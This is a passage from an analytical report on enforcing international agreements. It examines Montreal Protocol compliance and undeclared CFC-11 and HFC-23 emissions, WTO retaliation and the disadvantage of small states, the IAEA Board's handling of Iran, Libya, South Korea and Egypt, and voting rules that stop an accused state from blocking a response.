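The parties gave up and authorised an extraordinary meeting for the following July (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/21*). Until then, all five seats due for election stayed empty, including four with unopposed candidates. By July the group had two candidates, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded a warning that a vote might be necessary, which would be the first time in the Protocol's history that the parties had failed to reach consensus. Uzbekistan then withdrew, and the meeting elected Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway by acclamation in less than an hour, according to the *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

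The delay did little harm because the parties had scheduled the election before the Committee's next meeting. The quarrel was about who belonged to the group, and there is no sign that either side was trying to protect a violator. But it showed that a few determined governments can keep half the Committee's seats empty for months if the others insist on consensus. A government could use the same tactic to delay a case against a friendly government.

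### Violations that no country reports

The routine check compares a country's own figures with its limits, so it can't detect when those figures are wrong. Victor found that, up to the end of 1995, neither the Secretariat nor any party had formally challenged the accuracy of reported data. The Committee dealt with missing data but didn't pursue data that seemed doubtful.

Scientists exposed this weakness in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 for over a decade, but Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again.

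A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase to eastern China, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They estimated that emissions there were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes (one standard deviation). This was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no stations close enough to detect it.

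The parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate and urged every country to look for the source. China inspected foam manufacturers and shut down illegal producers. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also dropped back. The parties did not suspend any of China's rights.

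The parties may have gone easier on China than on North Korea because China was powerful or because it cooperated, and two cases are too few to tell which mattered more. CFC-11 counts as one ODP-tonne per tonne, so the extra emissions from eastern China were about 1,900 times as large as the 3.7 ODP-tonnes by which North Korea exceeded its production limit in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the treaty limits production and consumption, while the stations measured emissions, some of which can come from old foam and refrigerators. The Chinese government also acted against the producers, whereas North Korea left letters unanswered. An automatic penalty based on reported data would have missed the CFC-11.

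A similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant, has lasted longer. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much over a century as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the world emitted between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes more HFC-23 than countries' reports accounted for, equivalent to at least 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's scientific panel attributed 30 to 50% of the unexplained amount to eastern China. Chinese delegates described their efforts to find the sources, and asked why other countries weren't investigating their own emissions and why the United States was late in publishing its data.

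It is hard to find a country in violation because the obligation is to destroy HFC-23 from factories "to the extent practicable", which gives the Secretariat no number to check. At the 2025 meeting, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China, but the parties removed the reference to the region after others objected. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share atmospheric measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, but could not agree on the terms for setting up new monitoring stations.

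## Does near-automatic retaliation at the WTO work equally well for weak and strong states?

A country that wins a case at the WTO gets permission to retaliate almost automatically, without having to persuade other governments to punish the loser. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, members had to agree to punish North Korea. But the winner of a WTO case has to retaliate by itself, and the United States can do that far more effectively than Antigua.

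### How losing states gave up their veto

Winners had no such assurance under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO. GATT members decided by ordinary consensus, so the accused state could stop the others from setting up a panel to hear the complaint and, if it lost, from adopting the panel's report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (2012). Governments blocked reports much more often in the 1980s. *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (Chang, 2007) models the temptation to block as depending on how legally controversial the ruling is, so some vetoes may have reflected honest disagreement.

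The veto was not the only obstacle to retaliation under GATT. Members authorised it just once, in 1952, as Vidigal (2025) recounts in *Not So Member-driven After All*. After the United States restricted dairy imports, they let the Netherlands limit its purchases of American wheat flour to 60,000 tons in 1953, but the Dutch never used the permission. In 1962 Uruguay won a ruling against several countries, and the panel said it could ask to retaliate if they didn't comply. Uruguay didn't ask, even after a second report found in 1963 that violations had continued.

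The US Congress made a stronger dispute settlement system one of its main aims in the trade talks that began in 1986. On 1 January 1995, reverse consensus replaced the veto at the main stages of a case. Elsig and Eckhardt (2015), who studied GATT cases from the 1980s and interviewed negotiators, link this change to what American and European officials had learned from using the old procedure. According to Zimmermann's *WTO Dispute Settlement at Ten* (2005), members filed 324 complaints in the new system's first ten years, more than the GATT had handled in nearly five decades.

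### From complaint to retaliation

The table follows a dispute through the stages and deadlines in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*.

| Stage | Time limit | Can the losing state stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations between the two sides | 60 days | No; the complainant can then ask for a panel |
| Setting up the panel | By the second meeting that considers the request | Only at the first meeting |
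| Adopting the report | 9 months after members set up the panel, or 12 with an appeal | No, but it can appeal |
| Period for compliance | Usually no more than 15 months | No; an arbitrator sets the period if the two sides disagree |
| Authorising retaliation | 30 days after the compliance period ends | No, but it can demand arbitration |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days after the compliance period ends | No; the decision is final |

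Article 22 of the rules covers the last two stages. The winner can first try to negotiate compensation, but the loser doesn't have to offer any. If they reach no agreement within 20 days of the compliance deadline, the winner can ask to suspend some of its own obligations to the loser. Under Article 22.4, the yearly value of this retaliation must equal the harm that the violation does to the winner. If the loser thinks the winner has asked for too much, arbitrators settle the figure under Article 22.6, but they don't judge which products the winner should tax.

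The Congressional Research Service notes that the winner has no deadline for requesting authorisation to retaliate, and the winner can drop the matter at any point. The WTO's procedure therefore moves the political decision from the membership as a whole to one government.

A dispute that took all the time allowed in the table, including an appeal, would last about two and a half years, and panels have often overrun their deadlines. The loser owes nothing for the trade it blocked in the meantime. A government that wants only a year or two of protection can therefore break the rules without penalty, even though the WTO's safeguards clause offers a lawful route to protection.

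The deadlines late in a dispute also conflict. Members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the compliance deadline, but if the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, a panel has 90 days to decide. Governments have dealt with this by signing side agreements in individual disputes that let the panel finish first.

The rules also don't set out how to end retaliation when the loser says it has complied and the winner disagrees. The United States and Canada began retaliating in 1999 over the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU passed a new directive in 2003 and declared that it now complied. When the tariffs stayed, it brought its own case against the two countries. In 2008 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, concluded that it could not determine whether the EU had removed the offending measure, and recommended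 another panel. The United States and the EU made a deal in 2009 instead.

### Why equal retaliation puts unequal pressure on the loser

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with an online betting industry, won a case against American restrictions on foreign gambling services. In 2007 arbitrators valued its losses at $21 million a year. The lawyer Lorand Bartels calculates in ECDPM's *WTO Retaliation Rights for Developing Countries* that this was around 4% of Antigua's exports, while retaliation of the same value would have affected only 0.002% of American exports, a 2,000-fold difference. The rule that retaliation must equal the harm is the same for every country, but its effect depends on the size of both economies.

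Antigua never retaliated, and the United States didn't change its conduct. By 2018 Antigua was appealing to the WTO's Director-General for help. *Negative Reciprocity* (Froese 2024) reports that the United States had offered about $2 million, while the permitted retaliation would have added up to about $280 million by 2022.

The European Union was in a much stronger position when it won a case over American tax breaks for exporters. Arbitrators allowed it $4.043 billion a year in retaliation, almost 200 times Antigua's figure. The EU started with an extra tariff of 5% and raised it in steps to 14%. Congress had repealed the tax breaks by the time the tariff reached that level.

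The United States and Ecuador both won disputes against the EU over its rules on banana imports. Arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by $191.4 million a year in 1999, and Ecuador by $201.6 million in 2000. The United States placed tariffs on products that included French cheese and Scottish cashmere, which alarmed companies that had nothing to do with bananas. Ecuador did not retaliate, although it was allowed to do so by a larger amount. The EU agreed to new rules in 2001 but didn't reach a final deal with the Latin American exporters until 2012. Ecuador may have gained from American pressure, but a small country can't count on a powerful one having the same complaint.

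The amount of money is only part of the explanation. The United States also lost a case over the Byrd Amendment, a law that gave the proceeds of certain import duties to the American companies that had complained about foreign competition. The EU's share of the retaliation was only $27.8 million and Canada's $11 million, comparable to Antigua's $21 million, yet Congress repealed the law. Eight WTO members had permission to retaliate, including Japan, India and Brazil, so Congress faced a large group of important trading partners.

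Two strong states can also reach a stalemate. After the United States and the EU each won a case about the other's aircraft subsidies, they both imposed tariffs under WTO authorisations, worth $7.5 billion a year for the United States and $4 billion for the EU. Neither gave up its subsidies, and in 2021 they agreed to a five-year truce.

A tariff also hurts the country that imposes it, because its own companies and consumers pay more. Froese cites an estimate that American duties on washing machines raised $81 million for the government but cost consumers $1.5 billion in higher prices. A large economy can limit the damage by choosing goods it can buy elsewhere. Antigua relies on American imports but buys too few of them for its tariffs to matter to American exporters, and retaliating risks angering its biggest trading partner.

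Antigua therefore would gain little by retaliating and could lose much, and it has no obligation to retaliate. Middle-sized countries can have the same problem. In 2019 arbitrators allowed South Korea to retaliate by $84.81 million a year over American duties on washing machines, but it held back to avoid further angering the Trump administration.

The WTO offers small states a partial remedy called cross-retaliation. A state that wins a dispute normally has to retaliate in the same broad sector as the violation, and all goods count as one sector. If retaliating there is not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough, the state can suspend obligations under a different WTO agreement, such as the one on intellectual property. It could then let local companies copy foreign films or medicines, so its own people would pay less and the foreign copyright and patent owners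 would lose income.

Brazil used this threat successfully. In 2009 it won permission to retaliate for American cotton subsidies by up to $147.4 million a year, including by suspending intellectual property protections. The United States agreed to make annual payments, change some of its programmes and discuss the subsidies, and Brazil never retaliated. Antigua also had permission to ignore American copyrights and patents, but cross-retaliation did not make it less dependent on the United States.

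Bartels weighs several reforms that developing countries have proposed. Compulsory payments would spare the winner from harming its own economy, but somebody would have to enforce them, and the money may not reach the victim. In a dispute over music royalties that began with an Irish performing rights agency, the United States paid a different European agency. Another proposal would let a small winner auction its right to retaliate, but buyers may be scarce because the right ends as soon as the loser complies. Bartels prefers to count the wider economic losses that follow from lost trade when setting the limit on retaliation. This would raise the limit most for countries that depend heavily on a single export. It would narrow the gap between weak and strong states, but even ten times $21 million would be only 0.02% of American exports.

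### Who gained from the new system?

The uneven use of retaliation extends beyond a few famous disputes. In *Remedies and Compliance*, Vidigal (2022) lists 16 disputes in which the WTO had authorised retaliation by June 2022. The list marks retaliation as applied in six, not applied in nine and undetermined in one, a Chinese case decided that January. (The accompanying text puts the unused share at more than 70%, which doesn't match the list.) All six disputes in which retaliation was applied were between the United States and the EU, sometimes with other countries involved. Of the countries that won authorisation, only Antigua, Chile and Ecuador were outside the G20 group of large economies.

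Retaliation may also work as a threat that nobody has to carry out. By the end of 2019, members had requested consultations 535 times and panels had issued 205 original reports, but only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over retaliation. Vidigal infers that the parties resolved over 90% of disputes satisfactorily at an earlier stage. That is plausible for many disputes, but a small state that expects retaliation to fail has little reason to pay lawyers to request it, so in some of the disputes that never reached arbitration, the winner may have given up.

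Froese examined 26 cases that reached the retaliation stage, 18 of them against the United States. In an appendix, Froese judges that retaliation was a factor in resolving 19, including 7 of the 11 cases in which the authorisation was suspended. It was not a factor in six, and one was pending. Retaliation can be a factor in resolving a dispute without bringing about compliance. The 19 include the hormone dispute, although the EU has largely kept hormone-treated beef out, and a dairy dispute after which Canada kept its high tariffs. The six cases where it was not a factor include Antigua's and two in which Brazil and Canada won against each other over aircraft subsidies but traded too little with each other for tariffs to have much effect.

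In *Courts Matter!*, Zangl (2006) compared four pairs of similar disputes involving the United States, one from before the rules changed in 1995 and one from after, to see whether the change affected what governments do. One pair matches the dispute over export tax breaks with an earlier one over the scheme they had replaced, and another matches the banana dispute with an older one over citrus fruit. Zangl concludes that the more court-like procedure did change American behaviour. Matching the disputes by subject makes it less likely that the difference came from the issues at stake, but four pairs is a small sample. The opponents were European, so the comparison doesn't show how the United States would have treated a weak complainant.

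The political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt compared rich and poor complainants in 2003. They found that accused governments gave way more often after 1995, but that rich complainants gained more from the change, widening the gap between them and poor ones. They emphasised that complainants often get what they want by settling early. Settling early requires good trade lawyers, so part of poor countries' disadvantage arises long before anyone mentions retaliation.

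Developing countries have nevertheless used the system a great deal. Their share of new complaints rose from 25% in the first five years to over 60% in the next five, according to figures cited by Nottage (2009). But a few large countries account for much of this. A working paper, *Are Developing Countries Deterred from Using the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2007), counts 131 complaints from about 35 developing countries. Five members had brought most of these, and 80 to 90 members had taken no part in disputes. Countries with no grievance have no reason to complain, so low participation alone doesn't prove that weak states were deterred. Nottage does list the inability to retaliate and the fear of reprisals among the reasons poorer countries stay away.

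### Appealing to a court with no judges

The Appellate Body's seven judges serve four-year terms. WTO members appoint them by ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus, so any single government can keep a seat empty. The United States blocked individual judges in 2011 and 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019, the Appellate Body fell below the three judges needed to hear an appeal.

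American officials argued that the judges had gone beyond the agreements and acted as a world trade court that governments had never approved. The rules do forbid rulings that add to members' obligations, and critics of "judicial overreach" had raised the concern before the first judges took office. But the United States had also been the target in most of the cases that reached retaliation. Froese suggests that successful retaliation against US anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices, may have contributed to the blockage. If so, the system lost its court partly because enforcement worked against its most powerful member.

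Without judges on the Appellate Body, the losing state effectively has its veto back. Members can't adopt a panel report until any appeal is over, so a government can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The compliance period then never starts, so the winner can't request retaliation. By 2024 two Canadian complaints about American duties on softwood lumber were stuck on appeal, and in 2025 Vidigal wrote of the Appellate Body's "demise".

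The drafters protected panels against this kind of obstruction. If the two sides can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. The rules contain no such fallback for appointing Appellate Body members.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which lets the two sides of a dispute agree to arbitration. Participants promise in advance to take appeals against each other to arbitrators. The award binds both sides without a vote to adopt it, and the normal rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. This restores near-automatic enforcement among the participants, but it can't stop other members from blocking a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that can't hear the case. The United States did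 not join, so the arrangement didn't help countries that, like Antigua, had a dispute with it.

### Enforcement without a ruling

Powerful states can still retaliate when the WTO's procedure fails them. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. Canada, Mexico and the EU filed complaints but raised their own tariffs without waiting for a panel. The United States lifted its metal tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019, and in 2021 it exempted European metal up to a quota. South Korea avoided the steel tariff by accepting a hard cap at 70% of its earlier exports, which Froese considers a worse deal than the others got by retaliating. But Froese also notes that Canada and the EU trade far more with the United States than South Korea does, and that retaliation by China, Russia and Turkey brought no comparable settlement.

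The United States has since written this approach into its trade agreements. The 2020 "Phase One" agreement with China already relied on talks and then unilateral retaliation. *Comparing the Enforcement Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, a trade law blog post, covers the eight newer American deals whose texts were public by 19 February 2026. Seven of them, with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, allow either side to act under its own law if it "considers" that the other has not complied. It must seek consultations first only "when practicable". The clauses don't require an independent panel to find a violation or limit the response to the harm done.

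The eighth deal, with Bangladesh, provides only for American enforcement. If consultations fail, the United States may reimpose the tariff it announced in April 2025, on some or all Bangladeshi goods. The other seven deals formally give both sides the same enforcement rights, but El Salvador would find it as hard as Antigua did to put pressure on the United States and, unlike Antigua, would not have a ruling in its favour.

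## How has the IAEA Board used its freedom to decide?

The 35 states on the IAEA Board are free to decide whether a breach counts as non-compliance, because governments have never agreed on a definition of the term. They have this freedom even though the Board's duty to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council looks almost as strict as the WTO's rule for adopting rulings. Between 2003 and 2006, the Board dealt with undeclared nuclear work in four countries and found only two of them non-compliant.

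### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, breaks the procedure in Article XII.C of the Statute into five steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, the Secretariat.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
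4. The Board calls on the state to put things right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the Agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time. It "shall" call for a remedy and "shall" report, but these duties apply only to non-compliance that the Board itself has found. Goldschmidt accepts that it may decline to make a finding even when the Director General has reported a clear breach. The Board can also choose when to report a finding and how to word its resolution.

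Experts disagree about how binding the Board's duty to report a state is. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement with the Agency. Under the model text for these agreements, the Board "may" report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, concludes in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that in practice the Board has discretion over reporting.

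Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reads "may" differently, using a history of the negotiations. The drafters doubted that inspectors could ever prove that a state had diverted material to weapons, so they wanted to let the Board act on strong suspicion. They did not mean that the Board could make a finding and then withhold it from the Council. Carlson's reading seems better supported, but it constrains the Board less than it appears to, because a Board that doesn't want to report a state can avoid making the finding.

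The rule therefore gave governments a reason to argue over a single word. In 2003 the United States pressed the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance", which would have made it harder for the Board to avoid reporting Iran. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, recounts that ElBaradei asked the Agency's lawyers whether he had to use the term. He wrote "breaches" after they advised that he had a choice and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

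### Four countries, four outcomes

The table compares the four cases. Times run from the Director General's main report to the Board, which for Iran came in November 2003.

| | Libya (2004) | South Korea (2004) | Egypt (2005) | Iran (2003–2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | Over a decade of work towards uranium enrichment; weapon design documents | Enrichment of about 200 milligrams of uranium; plutonium separation experiments | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride; fuel rods with 10% enriched uranium; irradiation experiments | Centrifuge tests; experiments with about 830 kg of uranium compounds and metal |
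| How it came out | Libya announced it after talks with the United States and Britain | South Korea told the Agency | Agency staff noticed it in scientific papers | An Iranian opposition group made allegations in public |
| Secretariat's words | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Failures to report, "a matter of serious concern" | "Repeated failures" to report, "a matter of concern" | "breaches of its obligation to comply" |
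| Board's response | Finding and report to the Council after 19 days | No finding; a summary by the chair | No finding; a summary by the chair | Finding after 22 months; report to the Council after almost 27 |
| What followed | Praise from the Council; an end to some US sanctions | A clean conclusion from the Agency for 2007 | The Agency declared the reported issues closed in its statement for 2008 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |

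The Secretariat described Libya's and Iran's conduct in almost the same words, yet the Board took less than three weeks to decide Libya's case and almost two years to decide Iran's. Much of the delay in Iran's case came from a bargain with three European governments. In October 2003 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain flew to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The ministers said that if Iran did all this, the Board should be able to resolve the matter. Governments took this to mean that the three countries would not try to send the case to the Security Council that November.

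A second agreement, signed in Paris in November 2004, was more explicit. Iran would keep enrichment suspended as long as the Europeans did not support reporting Iran to the Council. The agreement collapsed the following summer, when a new Iranian government decided to resume uranium conversion, a step before enrichment. On 24 September 2005 the Board made its finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Russia and China still opposed involving the Council, so the Europeans removed that step from their draft. In January 2006 Iran began removing the Agency's seals from centrifuge equipment, and on 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against.

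In return for the delay, the Europeans got Iran to allow more inspections and hold back parts of its programme for a time, though Iran repeatedly tested the limits of what it had promised. But once the Board had treated a finding as something to bargain over, Iran could present the eventual decision as political. Goldschmidt notes that Iran has argued that the report to the Council "had no legal basis" and has exploited inconsistencies in how the Agency had handled other countries.

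### Iran again, twenty years later

The Board's June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to a later IAEA (2026) resolution. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting to the Council.

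Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the Agency. UN sanctions that the Council had suspended under a 2015 nuclear deal returned later in the year. In November the Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which the Agency puts at 440.9 kg.

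In June 2026 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, this time for keeping inspectors out of the damaged facilities, according to Davenport and Rostampour (2026) in *Arms Control Today*. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September. One of the 35 members did not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

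In 2006, Russia and China did not vote against reporting Iran to the Security Council, and UN sanctions followed before the end of that year. In 2026, they voted against a new report and joined Iran in a statement that it lacked a legal basis. Davenport and Rostampour think the Council is unlikely to respond because Russia and China have vetoes. The day after the vote, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described a deadlock in the UN sanctions committee.

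Russia and China may have been protecting a partner, but Iran also had an argument that it lacked in 2006. Its ambassador said the bombing had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The United States, which had bombed the sites and was at war with Iran by the time of the vote, was among the governments asking the Board to act. Political bodies can be too hard on an enemy or too soft on a friend, and it is difficult to tell from the votes alone which happened here.

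### Did the Board protect its friends?

South Korea's case is the main evidence of favouritism. Findlay reports that officials in Washington did not want an important ally treated like Iran, and that South Korea was said to be lobbying them intensely. At the Board meeting in November 2004, the American ambassador argued that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council, although the United States had been demanding a prompt report on Iran since the previous year. Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, thinks political considerations played "a dominant role". South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe.

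A more innocent explanation for the Board's leniency is that South Korea came forward by itself. It told the Agency about the enrichment experiments while preparing its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, and said that its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. But it had refused to acknowledge plutonium experiments in 1999 and had turned down requests to visit its laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003. Self-reporting doesn't explain the Board's leniency towards Egypt, because the Agency's own staff uncovered that case.

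The small quantities are a better explanation, at least for South Korea. Its 200 milligrams of enriched uranium were less than a hundred-thousandth of the 25 kg of uranium-235 the Agency uses as a rough threshold for a bomb. Egypt's case is less clear. Goldschmidt points out that Iran used only 1.6 kg of uranium gas to test centrifuges at one workshop, and that the Board did not consider this trivial. But Iran was also building a large enrichment plant, and the Agency saw no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in Egypt or South Korea.

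The four outcomes best match how well each state cooperated. Libya, South Korea and Egypt all helped the inspectors and were not punished, while Iran cooperated erratically and was sanctioned. A Board that made findings only for serious breaches, and recommended a mild response when the state cooperated, would have reached much the same results without favouring any state.

That explanation fits Romania's case less well. In 1992 its new government told the Agency that in 1985 the previous regime had secretly experimented with reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. Like South Korea, Romania reported itself and cooperated fully, and its experiments were only on a laboratory scale. The Board nevertheless had the Director General report the case to the Security Council, for information only. It did not report South Korea's experiments, which had gone on for longer.

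The Romanian government had invited the inspectors in and was exposing what its predecessors had done, so it had little reason to resist a report to the Security Council, while South Korea campaigned against one. The Board's practice may also have changed in the twelve years between the cases. One pair of cases can't prove favouritism, but South Korea's lobbying and American support probably helped it avoid a report.

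Carlson defends the Board on legal grounds. Under the safeguards agreements, the central question is whether a state has diverted material to weapons. A failure to declare something raises the suspicion that it has, but the state must have a chance to dispel it. In South Korea and Egypt, regulators were poorly trained or not independent enough, which could explain the failures without a weapons programme. The timing weakens this defence. The Board let South Korea off in November 2004, but the Agency did not conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its report for 2007. When the Board took up Egypt's case in 2005, the Agency was still checking whether Egypt's declarations were complete.

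The Board's treatment of South Korea may also have helped Egypt. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably had that earlier decision in mind and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran. Once the Board has made an exception for one state, it finds it harder to refuse one to the next.

### What discretion achieved in Libya

Libya provides the best argument for letting the Board decide case by case. It had worked on a secret weapons programme for years, a far worse violation than South Korea's or Egypt's. The Board found Libya in breach but reported this to the Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for what it was doing to correct it. Six weeks later the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to disarm.

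Libya gave up its enrichment equipment and weapon documents, and let inspectors go further than its agreements required. In return, the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya in April 2004 and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. France agreed to cooperate with Libya on civilian nuclear energy, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. An automatic penalty would have made confession less attractive. Findlay explains that Libya had Iraq in mind and wanted assurance that no Council member would use the report as grounds for military action.

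Most of Libya's rewards came from governments acting outside the Agency, so the Board deserves only part of the credit. The Board was also stricter with Libya than with South Korea at first. It found Libya in non-compliance and reported it promptly, and was lenient only in the response that followed. Libya's case therefore supports discretion over penalties much more than discretion over findings. Goldschmidt similarly argues that a report to the Council need not lead to sanctions. The Board could have reported South Korea on the same terms as Libya.

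Findlay wants the Board to keep its discretion over findings too, and argues that no one can make the process "machine-like and automatic". Blatant violations are easy to recognise but rare. More often inspectors have suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Findlay expects any written definition to cause new arguments over its meaning. Many breaches are trivial, and the staff can settle them without embarrassing a government.

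This informal approach had mixed results in Egypt, where inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in 2007 and 2008. After an Agency official mentioned the discovery at a conference, Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the Agency of incompetence or bad faith. ElBaradei threatened to send the Board a detailed account of Egypt's failings unless the ambassador withdrew the letter, and a conciliatory one arrived within days. The threat ended the quarrel, but in late 2010 Heinonen wrote that the question of the particles was still unresolved.

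### Goldschmidt's remedies

Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat every special report on a state's safeguards as a report of non-compliance unless the Secretariat explicitly stated otherwise in it. The Secretariat writes special reports when it has a particular concern about a state, in addition to its annual report on all countries. A progress report on an existing case would count only as a progress report. Under this rule, governments could no longer argue that a report was harmless because the word "non-compliance" was missing.

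In November 2008, for example, the Director General reported that Syria had denied inspectors access to sites and documents. The Board made no finding against Syria until 2011. Goldschmidt's rule would have required the Secretariat either to report the denial as non-compliance at once or to explain why it was not. The Board could still have declined to make a finding for just as long, but it would have had to do so openly, after its own staff had reported a violation.

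He also wanted the Board to go back and find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, and to report both cases for information only. For borderline cases, he recommended that the Secretariat name the states in its annual report. Naming states had worked before. The report for 2000 named five countries that had not agreed to provide early design information on new nuclear facilities, and within a year all of them except Iran had agreed.

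His other remedy was for the Security Council to adopt general resolutions before any particular case arose. One would require any state found in non-compliance and not cooperating fully to suspend enrichment and reprocessing temporarily. Another would apply if a state announced its withdrawal from the NPT after such a finding. It would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace and require the state to surrender the nuclear materials and equipment it had received under safeguards.

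This follows the theory of commitment closely. The five permanent members would agree to the response before they knew which state it would apply to, so they would have less reason to veto it. But by 2009 Russia and China could guess that the rule on enrichment might soon apply to Iran. Heavier automatic consequences could also make the Board more reluctant to reach a finding. It hesitated for 22 months over Iran when a finding led only to a report, and it might have hesitated longer if a finding had immediately required Iran to stop enrichment.

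A similar objection applies to the rule on special reports. If every such report amounted to an accusation, the Secretariat might write fewer of them and mention serious breaches only briefly in its annual report, which is less detailed and not fully public. Goldschmidt thought this risk very low, because the Secretariat would not dare to cover up something that might later prove to be part of a secret programme. The discovery would ruin the credibility of its inspections. The Secretariat could also soften an accusation by describing how the state had cooperated, and the Board could report the case for information only, as it did with Libya.

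His reply is convincing about concealment but less so about cautious wording. Heinonen told Findlay that some governments had pressed the Secretariat to leave "non-compliance" out of its report on Iran, and ElBaradei did leave it out. Heinonen also said that the Agency had suspected South Korea for up to a decade before acting, although other former safeguards staff dispute this. The more independent inspectors are from governments, the better they can resist such pressure.

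The Board has not adopted the rule on special reports. Findlay wrote in 2015 that the Board had chosen not to issue guidance on handling non-compliance, and praised the Secretariat's 2003 decision to stop treating the word "non-compliance" as obligatory. In 2022 Carlson was still calling for a common understanding of what the word meant. By Carlson's count, the Agency had by then reported six countries to the Security Council, not including South Korea and Egypt. The Security Council also had no general resolution that would have triggered a penalty after the findings against Iran in 2025 and 2026.

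## Which voting rules stop an accused state and its allies from blocking a response?

Other members of the IAEA Board outvoted Russia and China in 2026, but in the Security Council either of them alone can block a new penalty on Iran. Drafters have tried to prevent this by taking away the accused state's vote, or by having the response go ahead unless enough governments vote to stop it.

### Counting the votes

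Suppose a council has 20 members. One is the accused state, five are allies that will always protect it, and the other 14 want to respond. Under consensus minus one, everyone except the accused state must agree.

| Rule | Condition for a response | Result | How many of the 14 the accused state must win over to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 20 vote for it | No response | None |
| Consensus minus one | All 19 others vote for it | No response | None |
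| Two-thirds majority | 14 vote for it | Response | 1 |
| Three quarters needed to stop it | Fewer than 15 vote against it | Response | 9 |
| Reverse consensus | At least one member refuses to reject it | Response | 14 |

Consensus minus one removes only the accused state's vote, so any of its five allies can still block a response. The rule works only against a state with no allies on the council. Under the two-thirds rule, the response passes with no votes to spare, so the accused state can block it by bribing or frightening just one of the 14 governments in favor. If the council counted only votes cast, two of those governments could abstain and the response would still pass by 12 votes to 6.

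Reversing the default also changes the effect of an abstention. Suppose that only eight of the 14 are willing to vote against the accused state and the other six abstain. If a response needs a two-thirds majority, it is blocked, even if the council counts only votes cast. If instead three quarters must vote to stop the response, it goes ahead, because the accused state and its allies have only six votes. Governments that would rather not offend a powerful country can then help to punish it by abstaining.

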